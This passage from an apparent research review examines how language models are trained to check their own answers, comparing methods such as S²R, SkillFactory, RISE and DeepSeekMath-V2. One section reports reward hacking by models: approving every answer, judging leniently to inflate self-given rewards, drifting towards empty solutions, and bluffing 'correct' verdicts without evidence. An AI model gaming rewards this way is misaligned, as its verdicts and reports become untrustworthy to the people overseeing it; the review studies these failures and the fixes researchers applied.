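Search programs also let researchers choose how many dead ends to include in each example. Cai and colleagues, who had found that one dead end per example worked best for Countdown, ran the same test on Sudoku and Arc-1D. In Arc-1D, the model sees a few rows of numbers before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new row. The table shows accuracy after RL.

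| Task and dead ends per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc-1D, 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Arc-1D, 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Sudoku, 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku, 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku, 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku, 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. Their Sudoku trace shows why this may be so. At one point, the solver finds that a cell could contain 3, 4, 6 or 7 and tries 3. In an example without dead ends, the solver would always choose the right number at such a point, with no reason given in the text. A model can't learn to guess correctly from such examples, but examples with backtracking can teach it to try a number and go back if it fails.

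The evidence for a general rule is weak, though. It comes from three tasks, and the small Qwen model's jump from 0.0% to 28.9% and back to 0.0% looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of the number of dead ends. Output length may also have affected the results, since Sudoku outputs averaged over 7,000 tokens whenever the examples contained dead ends, and the usual limit during RL for models primed on long traces was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

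On Arc-1D, the small Qwen model reached 23.4% with RL alone and 90.1% after priming on direct solutions, which contain no backtracking. The program that produced these solutions used a small set of hand-written transformations, so the model learned from the solutions which rules to look for. Worked examples can therefore teach a model a lot about the task itself, which makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from checking.

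*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* found that detailed search traces could also make a model wordy and tie it to the program's search method. In its experiments on Countdown and Sudoku, backtracking did not always beat sampling several direct solutions, and the result depended on how many steps deep the search had to go.

### The model's own mistakes in S²R

A model trained on mistakes from other sources may not learn to recognise its own. For S²R, Ma and colleagues therefore sampled five answers to each problem in the MATH training set from the model they were about to train. They built traces of up to four attempts, with a verdict after each attempt. Every attempt but the last was wrong. They used longer traces for problems that were harder for the model.

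The model wrote the attempts, but Ma and colleagues prompted existing language models to write the checks, then filtered out the invalid ones. By default, these models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, but the researchers also collected checks that examined the answer without re-solving the problem. The table shows the error rates of the verdicts on first answers to MATH-500. The last column is the factor by which an accepting verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

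| Model and type of check | e− | e+ | (1 − e−)/e+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, re-solving | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without re-solving | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, re-solving | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, without re-solving | 0.24 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without re-solving | 0.17 | 0.32 | 2.6 |

Checking an answer without re-solving the problem caught more wrong answers than re-solving did, but it also rejected more right ones. Ma and colleagues chose it for their main experiments, although its verdicts were less accurate overall. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 61.6% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 83% of verdicts on right first answers and 68% on wrong ones. The overall figure also includes verdicts on later attempts, so those must have been considerably less accurate.

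During SFT, the model was trained to write the checks and the final correct solution. The wrong attempts stayed in the context but were excluded from the loss, so the model did not learn to reproduce them. RL then rewarded the correctness of either the last solution or every solution and verdict. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, and its last column gives the results for RL with the reward based on the last solution.

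| Model | Before training | SFT on QwQ traces | SFT on S²R traces | S²R after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 51.4% | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 51.0% to 81.6%, came from SFT alone, using 3,111 traces. RL on about 10,000 problems added another 2.8 points. SFT on the same number of QwQ traces gave almost the same accuracy as SFT on the S²R traces, with a difference of seven questions out of 500. Ma and colleagues did not continue the QwQ-trained models with RL in this comparison, so the results don't show which traces better prepare a model for RL.

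The large gain from SFT also seems to come mostly from better first attempts rather than from corrections. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers and made 2.0% of its right ones wrong. Together with a final accuracy of 81.6%, these rates imply that about 82% of first answers were already right, so reviewing them slightly lowered accuracy. First attempts may have improved because the examples taught the model how to present an answer, since scores for this base model vary greatly with the prompt template.

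The SFT stage had introduced a form of checking, and RL made it useful. When trained with a reward for the last solution, the model corrected 13.6% of its wrong first answers and changed only 1.0% of its right ones to wrong ones. By the same calculation, first answers improved by about one point, and reviewing them now added about 1.5 points instead of subtracting a little.

Rewarding every verdict was less helpful. It raised the verdicts' overall accuracy from 61.6% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong answers the model caught fell slightly, from 66.8% to 64.8%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from accepting more right answers, much as the tiny multiplication model became more lenient during RL.

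### How SkillFactory builds a trace

In SkillFactory, the model writes both the attempts and the checks. Sprague and colleagues construct the traces in five steps:

1. The model makes 64 attempts at each question, 16 with each of four prompts. One prompt asks it to think step by step. The others ask it to plan first, to consider alternatives, or to rephrase the question.
2. A program compares each answer with the known result and labels the attempt right or wrong.
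3. The model writes four critiques of each attempt, each ending in a verdict. The method keeps only critiques whose verdict agrees with the program.
4. For each trace, the method draws one to five right attempts and a smaller number of wrong ones, with their critiques. It shuffles them but saves one right attempt for the end.
5. It joins the pieces with stock phrases and adds tags that show where each attempt and critique begins and ends.

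The result for the numbers 4, 7 and 9 with target 43 could look like this invented trace:

| Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 4 × 7 = 28, and 28 + 9 = 37. My answer is 4 × 7 + 9. | A wrong attempt |
| First, 4 × 7 = 28, then 28 + 9 = 37. This is not 43, so the answer is incorrect. | A critique of that attempt |
| "My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again." | A stock phrase |
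| 9 × 4 = 36, and 36 + 7 = 43. My answer is 9 × 4 + 7. | A right attempt |
| First, 9 × 4 = 36, then 36 + 7 = 43. The answer is correct. | A critique of that attempt |
| "Let me verify my answer." | A stock phrase |
| I need 43. Taking away 7 leaves 36, which is 4 × 9. My answer is 7 + 4 × 9. | Another right attempt, saved for the end |
| First, 4 × 9 = 36, then 7 + 36 = 43. The answer is correct. | A critique of that attempt |

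The model wrote the second and third attempts without seeing the first, so they are fresh attempts rather than repairs of the earlier mistake. The analysis of step-by-step checking also assumes fresh attempts. Training on such traces might encourage a model to start over instead of repeating itself, though the experiments don't test this.

Most checks in these traces confirm the answer being checked. If there are enough right and wrong attempts, the average trace has three right ones and one wrong one, and about 46% of traces contain no wrong attempts. An S²R trace ends as soon as the model accepts an answer, but SkillFactory traces often continue after the right answer to check it again.

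The filter ensures that the verdicts in the training data are correct, but not that the model can judge answers. If the model guessed at random, four critiques would still include at least one correct verdict for 94% of attempts. The filter also doesn't check the reasoning behind a verdict. In one trace, a trained SkillFactory model correctly rejects an answer to 756 × 322 but gives the product as 245,992 instead of 243,432. For Countdown, the prompt reduces this problem by including two sample critiques that recalculate the expression.

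### SkillFactory's results on Countdown

Sprague and colleagues used 4,000 three-number puzzles to create the SFT data for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and another 1,000 for GRPO. They tested the model on puzzles with four to six numbers. They compared SkillFactory with priming on R1 traces and with two other priming methods, STaR and BOLT. STaR repeatedly trains a model on its own correct attempts, without critiques. Their version of BOLT uses traces that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing ten examples from Claude Sonnet 4.

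| Priming | Average before RL | Average after RL | Four numbers, after RL | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| STaR | 2.6% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| BOLT | 0.5% | 13.7% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| R1 traces | 11.7% | 21.2% | 31.4% | 15.2% | 17.0% |
| SkillFactory | 2.8% | 25.1% | 42.1% | 19.2% | 13.9% |

SkillFactory scored far below R1 distillation before RL and above it afterwards. STaR also trains on the model's own attempts, but only the correct ones, and it finished below RL alone, so correct solutions were not enough to improve on RL. SkillFactory adds failures, critiques and more varied prompts, and this comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

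Most of SkillFactory's average lead over RL alone came from four-number puzzles, which are only one step harder than the training puzzles. With six numbers the lead disappeared, and R1 distillation did better. Puzzles with more numbers have many more combinations to try, and checking answers reliably doesn't make a correct combination easier to find.

Larger models also gained from SkillFactory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 37.0% with SkillFactory followed by RL, compared with 36.4% with R1 distillation followed by RL and 25.7% with RL alone. The difference between SkillFactory and R1 distillation here is too small to mean much. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached 65.3% with SkillFactory, compared with 59.6% with R1 distillation and 51.1% with RL alone.

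To test the order of attempts, Sprague and colleagues built traces that did not have to end with a right attempt or contain more right attempts than wrong ones. After training on these traces, the small Qwen model wrote an average of 10.7 answers per response on four-number Countdown, compared with 2.3 for the standard version. Its F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.58 for right answers and stayed at 0.97 for wrong ones. Ending every example with a right answer and a correct verdict seems to teach a model when to stop, although the test also changed the balance of right and wrong attempts, which could be responsible instead.

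The accuracy figures for this and the other ablations come from tasks outside Countdown, where the standard version averaged 32.0%. Dropping the rules on order and balance lowered this average to 24.1%, removing the critiques lowered it to 23.3%, and using a single prompt lowered it to 29.0%. Another version skipped SFT and used a prompt with examples to encourage the same format during RL. It averaged 25.8% on these tasks, but the researchers report that it did well on Countdown. On Countdown, a good prompt may therefore provide some of the benefit of priming, as it did in Sharma's experiment.

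### Why accuracy before RL is a poor guide

A model can learn to check its answers and retry before it does either well. Suppose a model can make up to four independent attempts at a puzzle, each with a 20% chance of being right, and its fourth answer is accepted without a check. If it accepts half of its earlier answers whether they are right or wrong, its accuracy is still 20%. If RL trains it to reject only 10% of right answers and accept only 10% of wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 49%, even though each attempt still has a 20% chance of being right. A model that gets 30% right but never retries would start ahead, but it could improve only by getting better at solving puzzles.

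S²R's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account, since RL improved the model's corrections more than its first answers. For SkillFactory there is also a simpler reason. The 2.8% score is for puzzles with four to six numbers, but RL used three-number puzzles, on which the model could succeed more often, so the low score doesn't mean that RL had few successes to learn from.

Priming traces can also be accurate but lack variety. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of priming on iGSM and on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. A program wrote one set of traces, all of them correct. On iGSM, models trained on these traces had some of the best results after SFT but then improved little with RL.

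Yao and colleagues' own method, Tailor, starts from the model's failures. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, analyses these failures and writes 25 instructions for recovering from them. It then solves new problems, following one of the instructions each time. Tailor led to the highest accuracy after RL in every test except Qwen2.5-0.5B on iGSM, where priming on the four behaviours from the study by Gandhi and colleagues did slightly better. Yao and colleagues suggest that such a small model could not learn so many patterns.

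Using only four instructions with the same number of traces led to lower accuracy after RL, which supports using varied instructions. But variety helped only while the traces still made sense. Raising DeepSeek-V3's sampling temperature to 1.6 severely degraded its traces, and the model trained on them scored close to zero after RL. The instructions also cover more than verification, so the experiment doesn't show that varied checks in particular were responsible for the higher accuracy.

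These results seem to conflict with Arc-1D, where program-written traces with no dead ends were the best preparation. The difference may come from how much of the task the examples cover. If a short list of rules solves nearly every puzzle, a model that has learned them has little need to explore.

A model that scores well before RL can also do well after it. *PriFT* (2026) compares several forms of SFT followed by the same RL. DFT, an existing method, produced a better model than standard SFT did, but that model gained less from RL. PriFT's own method did well at both stages, and its best version finished 5 points ahead of the strongest alternative on Qwen3-8B-Base. Comparing two sets of priming traces reliably therefore requires running RL after both.

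### When priming does not help

Priming can also leave a model worse off than RL alone, as STaR and BOLT did on Countdown. In another experiment by Sprague and colleagues, on mathematics and science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.0% with RL alone but 33.5% when it was first trained on 1,000 QwQ traces. With 10,000 traces, it averaged 42.5% after RL. The smaller set may have disrupted how the model already reasoned without fully teaching it QwQ's style. The training limit of 4,096 tokens, which is short for that style, may have made this worse.

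*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports a similar case in video question answering. A Qwen2.5-VL model scored 66.1%, 71.2% and 56.4% on three benchmarks after RL alone, but 61.7%, 64.3% and 53.5% when the researchers fine-tuned it on an existing set of reasoning traces before RL. This fine-tuning had lowered its scores, and RL recovered little of the loss. The researchers blame the low quality of the traces, and they left this stage out of their final method.

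In other cases, priming makes training steadier without improving the result. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence and records facts before answering. Its final accuracy was about the same with and without SFT before RL. But without SFT, training occasionally collapsed, and the agent wrote garbled commands that the software could not run. A primed model that scores higher in a single experiment may therefore have avoided a collapse rather than learned to reason better.

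The content of the priming data made a clearer difference in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which trained agents on written critiques. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with 300 steps of GRPO after no priming, priming on an expert model's traces, or priming on critiques. The model primed on expert traces earned a higher reward than the unprimed model on the training tasks but did no better on new tasks. The model primed on critiques scored about 5% higher than either alternative on new tasks, and it matched the unprimed model's best result after about 60 steps. The researchers suspect that copying the expert's solutions taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then strengthened. They tested only one model on one benchmark.

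## Training a model to judge its own answers first

Fine-tuning on worked examples of checking trains the model to reproduce those checks word for word. Rewarding the model for correctly judging its own answers instead lets it work out how to check them. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful check.

The model also learns from its failed checks, because GRPO makes the reasoning behind a wrong verdict less likely. Fine-tuning on example checks, such as the filtered ones in *S²R*, does not do this.

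Because the verdict stage is itself RL, teaching verification "before RL" here means before RL on solving problems.

### RL on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues took the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave each 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. One copy of each model earned rewards only for solving, and another only for judging. A step of verdict training works as follows:

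1. The current model gives eight answers to each of 128 questions, and a program marks all 1,024.
2. A filter removes malformed or overlong answers, answers without a single final result, and every question that the model got wrong all eight times.
3. From the rest, the method picks 128 answers to a wide range of questions, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges each of these answers eight times, and GRPO rewards the correct verdicts.

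With the equal split, a model that always answered "right" would earn only half the possible reward. Each step updates the model on 1,024 responses, the same number as when training it to solve problems, but the model has to generate about twice that many.

The table shows average accuracy at solving problems on six mathematics benchmarks, with the average length of a solution.

| Model | RL on solving | Tokens | RL on verdicts | Tokens |
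|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Models trained with RL to judge answers solved problems as well as models trained with RL to solve them, even though the reward for judging never depended on solving a problem. To test whether training on solving also improved judging, Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

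| Model | Verdicts correct, untrained | After RL on solving | After RL on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the two smaller models, practice at solving problems left verdicts unchanged or made them worse. The largest model gained almost as much from solving practice as from verdict training, so the asymmetry that Chen and colleagues emphasise may be partly a feature of small models. They did not train a larger model.

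Judging could teach solving partly because judging often includes solving. In the paper's notation, the model receives only the question and the final answer, though other passages refer to judging a solution. Without the working, the obvious way to judge an answer is to solve the problem again and compare. If the new solution is right, the verdict will be right too. If it is wrong, it will usually differ from the given answer, so the model will reject that answer, which is correct only for the half of the answers that are wrong. The verdict reward therefore indirectly favours correct solutions. *S²R* found that models tend to check by re-solving even when they can see the working. The tiny transformers of Yu and colleagues also solved more problems after learning to verify, but they predicted labels for single steps and had no opportunity to re-solve a whole problem.

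### How much either kind of training added

The main comparison by Chen and colleagues leaves out the models' scores before RL, so it doesn't show how much either kind of RL changed them. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the same three Instruct models in *Trust, But Verify*, using five of the six benchmarks, all but AIME 2025. The table compares averages over those five.

| Model | Untrained | After RL on solving | After RL on verdicts |
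|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.8% | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 43.1% | 43.8% |

On these figures, the small model gained 8 to 10 points and the large one only 2 to 3. The baseline is approximate. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and Chen and colleagues at 0.6, which probably makes the untrained models look worse than they would have under Chen and colleagues' set-up. On the Minerva benchmark, however, the untrained 7B model scored 35.9% and both trained versions about 25%, which suggests a difference in prompts or grading. Without Minerva, the 7B model gained 5.0 points from training on solving and 5.9 from training on verdicts.

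RL on solving may also have been a weak baseline, so matching the solving runs of Chen and colleagues is less impressive than it sounds. In those runs, the 3B and 7B models scored 59.6% and 70.9% on MATH-500, down from 61.0% and 73.8% before training. RL on verdicts raised the same models to 65.6% and 74.7%. Liu and colleagues applied RL on solving to the corresponding base models, which started much lower, and reached 64.2% and 74.5%.

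Chen and colleagues report an untrained score for the smallest model, using the most common of 32 answers. On MATH-500 it was 52.2%, compared with 54.2% after RL on solving and 55.2% after RL on verdicts. These gains are much smaller than those for single answers, so much of the improvement from both kinds of training may come from this model answering more consistently.

Chen and colleagues think the solutions are shorter because a model with better judgement checks its work only when something is wrong. But verdict training never rewarded long solutions, and solving training may have made solutions longer, which could also explain the difference. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right without the solution lengths for the untrained models.

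More direct evidence comes from a test in which models had to continue from flawed reasoning. Chen and colleagues collected the reasoning that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for 1,545 problems from several benchmarks. GPT-4.1 rewrote this reasoning as opening passages of various lengths and inserted mistakes. The model trained to judge answers reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model or the model trained to solve problems, which did only slightly better than the untrained one.

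The two trained models were about equally good at ordinary problems, so greater problem-solving skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The verdict-trained model may have found the mistakes, or it may have been more likely to discard the given passage and start again. Error-free passages could have separated these two explanations, but this test had none, and neither did the planted-error test on OLMo 2. The mistakes also came from GPT-4.1 rather than from the model being tested.

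### Verdicts first, solving second

Chen and colleagues also tested the order of training. They gave a model 400 steps of verdict training followed by 600 steps of solving, and compared this schedule with several other ways of using 1,000 steps. One of these alternated the two, with a phase of verdict training after every few steps of solving.

| Schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
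| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Verdicts first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Both within every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training on verdicts first did better than training on solving alone at the two smaller sizes, by 1.4 and 0.6 points, and slightly worse at the largest. It never differed from training on verdicts alone by more than 0.4 points, so after 400 steps of verdicts, 600 steps of solving had about the same effect as 600 more steps of verdicts. If learning to judge made a model learn more from later RL on solving, this schedule should have clearly outperformed both single-task schedules, and it did not.

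The result isn't a clear failure either, because the verdicts-first models did as well as the solving-only models or better with 40% fewer solving steps, though each verdict step requires extra sampling. Some important comparisons are missing. The model's accuracy after the first 400 steps would show how much the solving stage added, and a run with solving first would show whether the order matters or only the mixture. The reported comparison also measures only solving accuracy, so it's unclear whether the model could still judge answers well after 600 steps without practice.

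The alternating schedule has the best average at 1.5B and 7B and is 0.1 points behind verdicts alone at 3B. These differences are small and reported without error bars, but if they are real, a developer should keep verdict training going during RL on solving instead of finishing it beforehand. The 7B averages depend heavily on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where solving alone scored 18.1% and verdicts first 12.5%. Over the other five benchmarks, verdicts first is 0.9 points ahead of solving alone, and alternating is 0.9 points ahead of verdicts first.

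### Training both together

Two NeurIPS 2025 papers describe training models to solve problems and judge solutions in the same run. In RISE, the method of Liu and colleagues, a solution earns 1 if its boxed final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if there is no box. The model then sees some of its solutions again, along with these rules, and predicts each score. Its prediction earns a reward on the same scale. The main runs had one solution to judge for every eight problems to solve.

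Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on 8,523 problems from MATH. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The last column is what a model would score by calling every RISE answer wrong. (It is slightly too high, because an answer without a box needs a different score.)

| Model | Solving, RL on solving → RISE | Verdicts, RL on solving → RISE | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
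| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

A good part of the large gain in verdict accuracy requires no skill at judging answers. Models trained with RL only to solve problems accepted nearly every answer, so their verdicts were right about as often as their answers. On hard benchmarks most answers are wrong, so a model can improve a great deal just by rejecting more of them. The small RISE model's verdicts on AIME were 85.0% accurate, but it solved only 2.9% of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 97%. MATH-500 gives better evidence that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because its verdicts there were 75.9% accurate, while accepting every answer would have scored 54.6%.

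Solving improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. RISE models wrote slightly more checks while solving, with the share of solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" rising by about one percentage point for the 3B and 7B models and hardly at all for the 1.5B model.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model to judge stored answers from a finished solving run instead of its own current answers, its solving accuracy stayed about the same but its verdicts became clearly less accurate. This is a problem for any separate stage that trains a model to judge answers before it learns to solve, since the model's mistakes will change once RL on solving begins.

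Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, also used recent answers, keeping those from the last 60 steps. They found that giving every correct verdict a reward of 1 was ineffective because right answers soon dominated the data, so they scaled the reward by difficulty. If G_c of a problem's G attempts are right and G_i are wrong, accepting a right answer earns 2G_i/G and rejecting a wrong one earns 2G_c/G.

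When six of eight attempts are right, the reward is 0.5 for correctly accepting an attempt and 1.5 for correctly rejecting one. A model averages 0.375 whether it accepts all eight (6/8 × 0.5) or rejects all eight (2/8 × 1.5). Judging every attempt correctly doubles the average to 0.75.

However, the paper's formula for GRPO cancels most of this scaling. All verdicts in a group concern the same answer, so the correct ones all earn the same reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of its size. The scaled reward then acts mainly as a filter, because verdicts on problems with only right or only wrong attempts earn nothing. This filter may be useful by itself, since the scaled reward led to clearly better verdicts in the 7B model and slightly better ones in the 1.5B model.

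| Average over five benchmarks | Untrained | RL on solving | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.3% | 52.9% | 56.6% |

The second model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, gained 3.7 points more from joint training than from training on solving alone, the largest benefit for solving in either paper. Its verdicts on AIME 2024 were only 56.7% accurate, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. However, using its probability of answering "Yes" as an extra weight in a vote among 16 answers raised accuracy to 57.7%, from 52.0% with an ordinary vote, which shows that a model can rank its answers usefully even if its cutoff for accepting them is poor.

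Chen and colleagues included this kind of joint training in their comparison, as "both within every step", and at 7B it did worse than training on solving alone. So the benefit for solving seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

More recent methods need less computation. *LaSeR* (2025) takes a self-assessment from the model's last token, with no separate written check. In *FABSVer*, the model writes its solution, answer and verdict in one response, and training took 51–71% as long as with RISE. Average solving accuracy was 26.6%, 33.9% and 44.1% at the three model sizes, higher than RISE at each size. However, the two smaller models first had a short round of SFT on correct responses from the 7B run, which may account for part of their lead.

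### A prover that grades its own proofs

All these methods rely on a final answer that a program can compare with a reference, which a proof doesn't have. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier first and used it to reward a prover. Human experts graded proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and grade it, and its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's.

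The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the listed flaws were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The grades were no more accurate than before, so a correct grade had been a poor guide to the quality of the analysis behind it.

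The prover writes a proof and then grades it. When Shao and colleagues simply asked for both, the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore weighted the verifier's grade for the proof at 0.76 in the reward and the prover's self-assessment at 0.24. The table covers the case where the prover describes the faults accurately.

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
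|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for reporting a fault than for not reporting it, and a higher reward still for fixing it. This encourages the prover to look for mistakes before it finishes.

Shao and colleagues put verdict training first on a much larger scale than in the Qwen experiments. In each round, they trained the verifier and then initialized the prover from it. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined proving and verifying, so the procedure resembles the alternating schedule more than a single early stage. They did not compare it with a prover that had no verifier training, so the effect of the order is unknown.

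As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. The model used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem, writing 64 analyses of each, and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is the strongest evidence that a model can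 learn to judge its own work in a domain without simple answers, but the result also reflects a very capable base model and heavy search, not just verifier training.

### Earning the reward without checking better

The simplest shortcut is to give the same verdict every time, which *FABSVer* calls free-riding. Early in training, its models called nearly every answer correct, and their verdict reward rose only because their answers improved. Their verdicts began to improve separately once progress on solving had slowed.

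The reward in *FABSVer* partly encourages this. A right answer scores 1 if the model labels it correct and 0.5 if the model labels it incorrect, while a wrong answer scores 0.25 if the model labels it incorrect and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being right, labelling it correct scores p on average, and labelling it incorrect scores 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.25p. Labelling it correct therefore scores higher whenever p exceeds one third, so a model that maximises this reward will label many answers correct when it has evidence that they are probably wrong. The grading rule in *DeepSeekMath-V2* puts the threshold at one half when the proof is either perfect or fatally flawed.

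When a model trains on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it gains nothing by always giving the same verdict. It could still beat chance by judging the question and ignoring the answer, because right answers come more often from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. Equal numbers of both for each question would prevent this, but Chen and colleagues balanced only the batch as a whole. Zhang and colleagues ran into a cruder shortcut, in which the 7B model gave a verdict with no reasoning, and they added a penalty of 0.5 to stop it.

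A model that both solves problems and judges solutions can also make its answers easier to judge. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare pairs of its own solutions, because models that score one solution at a time tend to overrate plausible wrong ones. To prevent an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the solver drifts towards empty or trivially wrong answers, they restricted which solutions could be paired. With this restriction, joint training improved single-attempt accuracy on programming problems by up to 8.7% over standard RL.

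The danger is greater when no outside program checks the model's verdicts. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a model's own verdicts as the reward for its answers to prompts with several requirements. The model could then get more reward by judging more leniently. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues countered this by continuing to train the judge on labelled examples and by penalising inflated approval.

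Some rewards check only one of the two verdicts. In the programming task of *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can show that a program is faulty by finding a case where it differs from a reference program, but the reward is also given for the verdict "correct" without proof, even when that verdict is false. Models that were better at producing the evidence bluffed less. A model that can't yet find faults may therefore learn to approve every program before it learns to find them, which is a reason to teach it some checking before training it with such a reward.

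## Whether written checks change answers

Most of the checks that a reasoning model writes after reaching an answer leave that answer as it was. Kang and colleagues followed the candidate answers through traces from eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They collected 3,427 traces per model. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next were confirmatory, and corrective passages mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 points. (The average token counts in the paper's appendix imply a somewhat lower range, about 15–41%.)

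A corrective share below 2% can still raise accuracy because it is a share of passages, and one problem can have several. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.94 candidate answers per trace, with almost six passages between them. Its final answers were 5.2 points more accurate than its first ones, which cut its errors by two thirds. To produce that gain, corrections needed to outnumber new mistakes by only 0.9% of passages.

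Kang and colleagues also tested stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first sentence that contained a candidate answer. A small model read each sentence as Qwen3-8B wrote it, and once it found a candidate, Qwen3-8B had to give its final answer. The table compares the resulting loss in accuracy with the gain that the traces had suggested came from the later text.

| Benchmark | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain after the first answer | Loss from stopping there |
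|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The two columns agree on average but differ on individual benchmarks, which measurement errors in both could explain. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many answers in Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 are expressions, so unreadable first answers may produce more false corrections on those two benchmarks. Stopping may instead cause more errors on AIME, where the small model may mistake an intermediate result for the final answer and cut off a long solution. The overall value of 3 to 4 points is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks.

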